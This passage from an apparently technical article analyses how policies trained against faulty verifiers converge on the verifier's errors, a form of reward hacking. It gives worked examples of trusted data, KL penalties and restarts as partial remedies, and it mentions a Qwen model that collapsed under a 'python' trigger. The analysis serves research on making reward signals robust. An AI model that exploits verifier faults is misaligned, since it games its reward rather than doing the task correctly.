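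They then used its feedback to train a policy that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy's first-attempt success rate rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest, while the same number of extra steps of ordinary reinforcement learning brought no gain. But the policy was still rewarded for matching the answer key, so a wrong target did not cause the plateau. Most of the improvement also did not require retraining the verifier. The average success rate over both sets rose from 23.7% to 29.8% with the policy's own feedback and to 31.2% with the retrained verifier's. The result is better evidence that feedback can restart exploration than that retraining a verifier corrects a wrong reward.

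### Trusted data, KL penalties and restarts

Trusted data contain outside information, so keeping them in every round does move the end point. Consider the one-dimensional filter from Yi and colleagues' analysis, where each round shrinks the distance to the verifier's centre by a factor $\rho$. If a share $\lambda$ of every training set is real data and the samples are large, the loop ends at a distance from the truth of

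$$\frac{(1-\lambda)(1-\rho)}{1-(1-\lambda)\rho}\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the verifier's own distance from the truth. With $\rho = 0.8$ and $\Delta = 0.2$, the loop ends 0.2 from the truth without real data, 0.089 with 20% real data and 0.033 with 50%. Trusted data therefore correct part of the error, but only if there are enough of them. Reusing the same 100 real samples would add an error of its own, typically about 0.1. Expert solutions to one set of prompts also may not help with a verifier fault that matters only on others.

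A KL penalty keeps the policy near a reference model but adds no information about which outputs are right. In the two-style example, suppose the policy can change only how often it uses each style. The penalized optimum multiplies the initial odds of code by $e^{0.7/\beta}$, because code earns 0.7 more reward on average. Code starts at 1% of outputs and ends at 3.9% with $\beta = 0.5$, but at 92% with $\beta = 0.1$. The stronger penalty also restricts legitimate learning, even with a perfect verifier.

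A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model can stop a policy before it reaches the verifier's optimum. If training periodically replaces the reference with the latest policy, as DeepSeek did, the penalty only slows the policy's movement toward that optimum. With $\beta = 0.5$ and four periods, each run to the optimum of its penalized objective, code would rise to 73% of outputs.

Restarting each round from the base model does not correct a wrong target either. It removes changes accumulated in the parameters, which may explain why it helped ReST-EM on some tests, but the new model still learns from outputs that the old policy generated and the faulty verifier accepted. Yi and colleagues' regression loop refits its parameters from the data every round and still converges to the verifier's centre.

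Restarting from the untrained model is much more useful after someone repairs the verifier. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the Qwen model that collapsed with the "python" trigger could solve only 4% of problems in 16 attempts, while the untrained model could solve 86%. With a corrected verifier, the untrained model would therefore have far more correct outputs to learn from, provided the engineer also discards the data the collapsed model produced.
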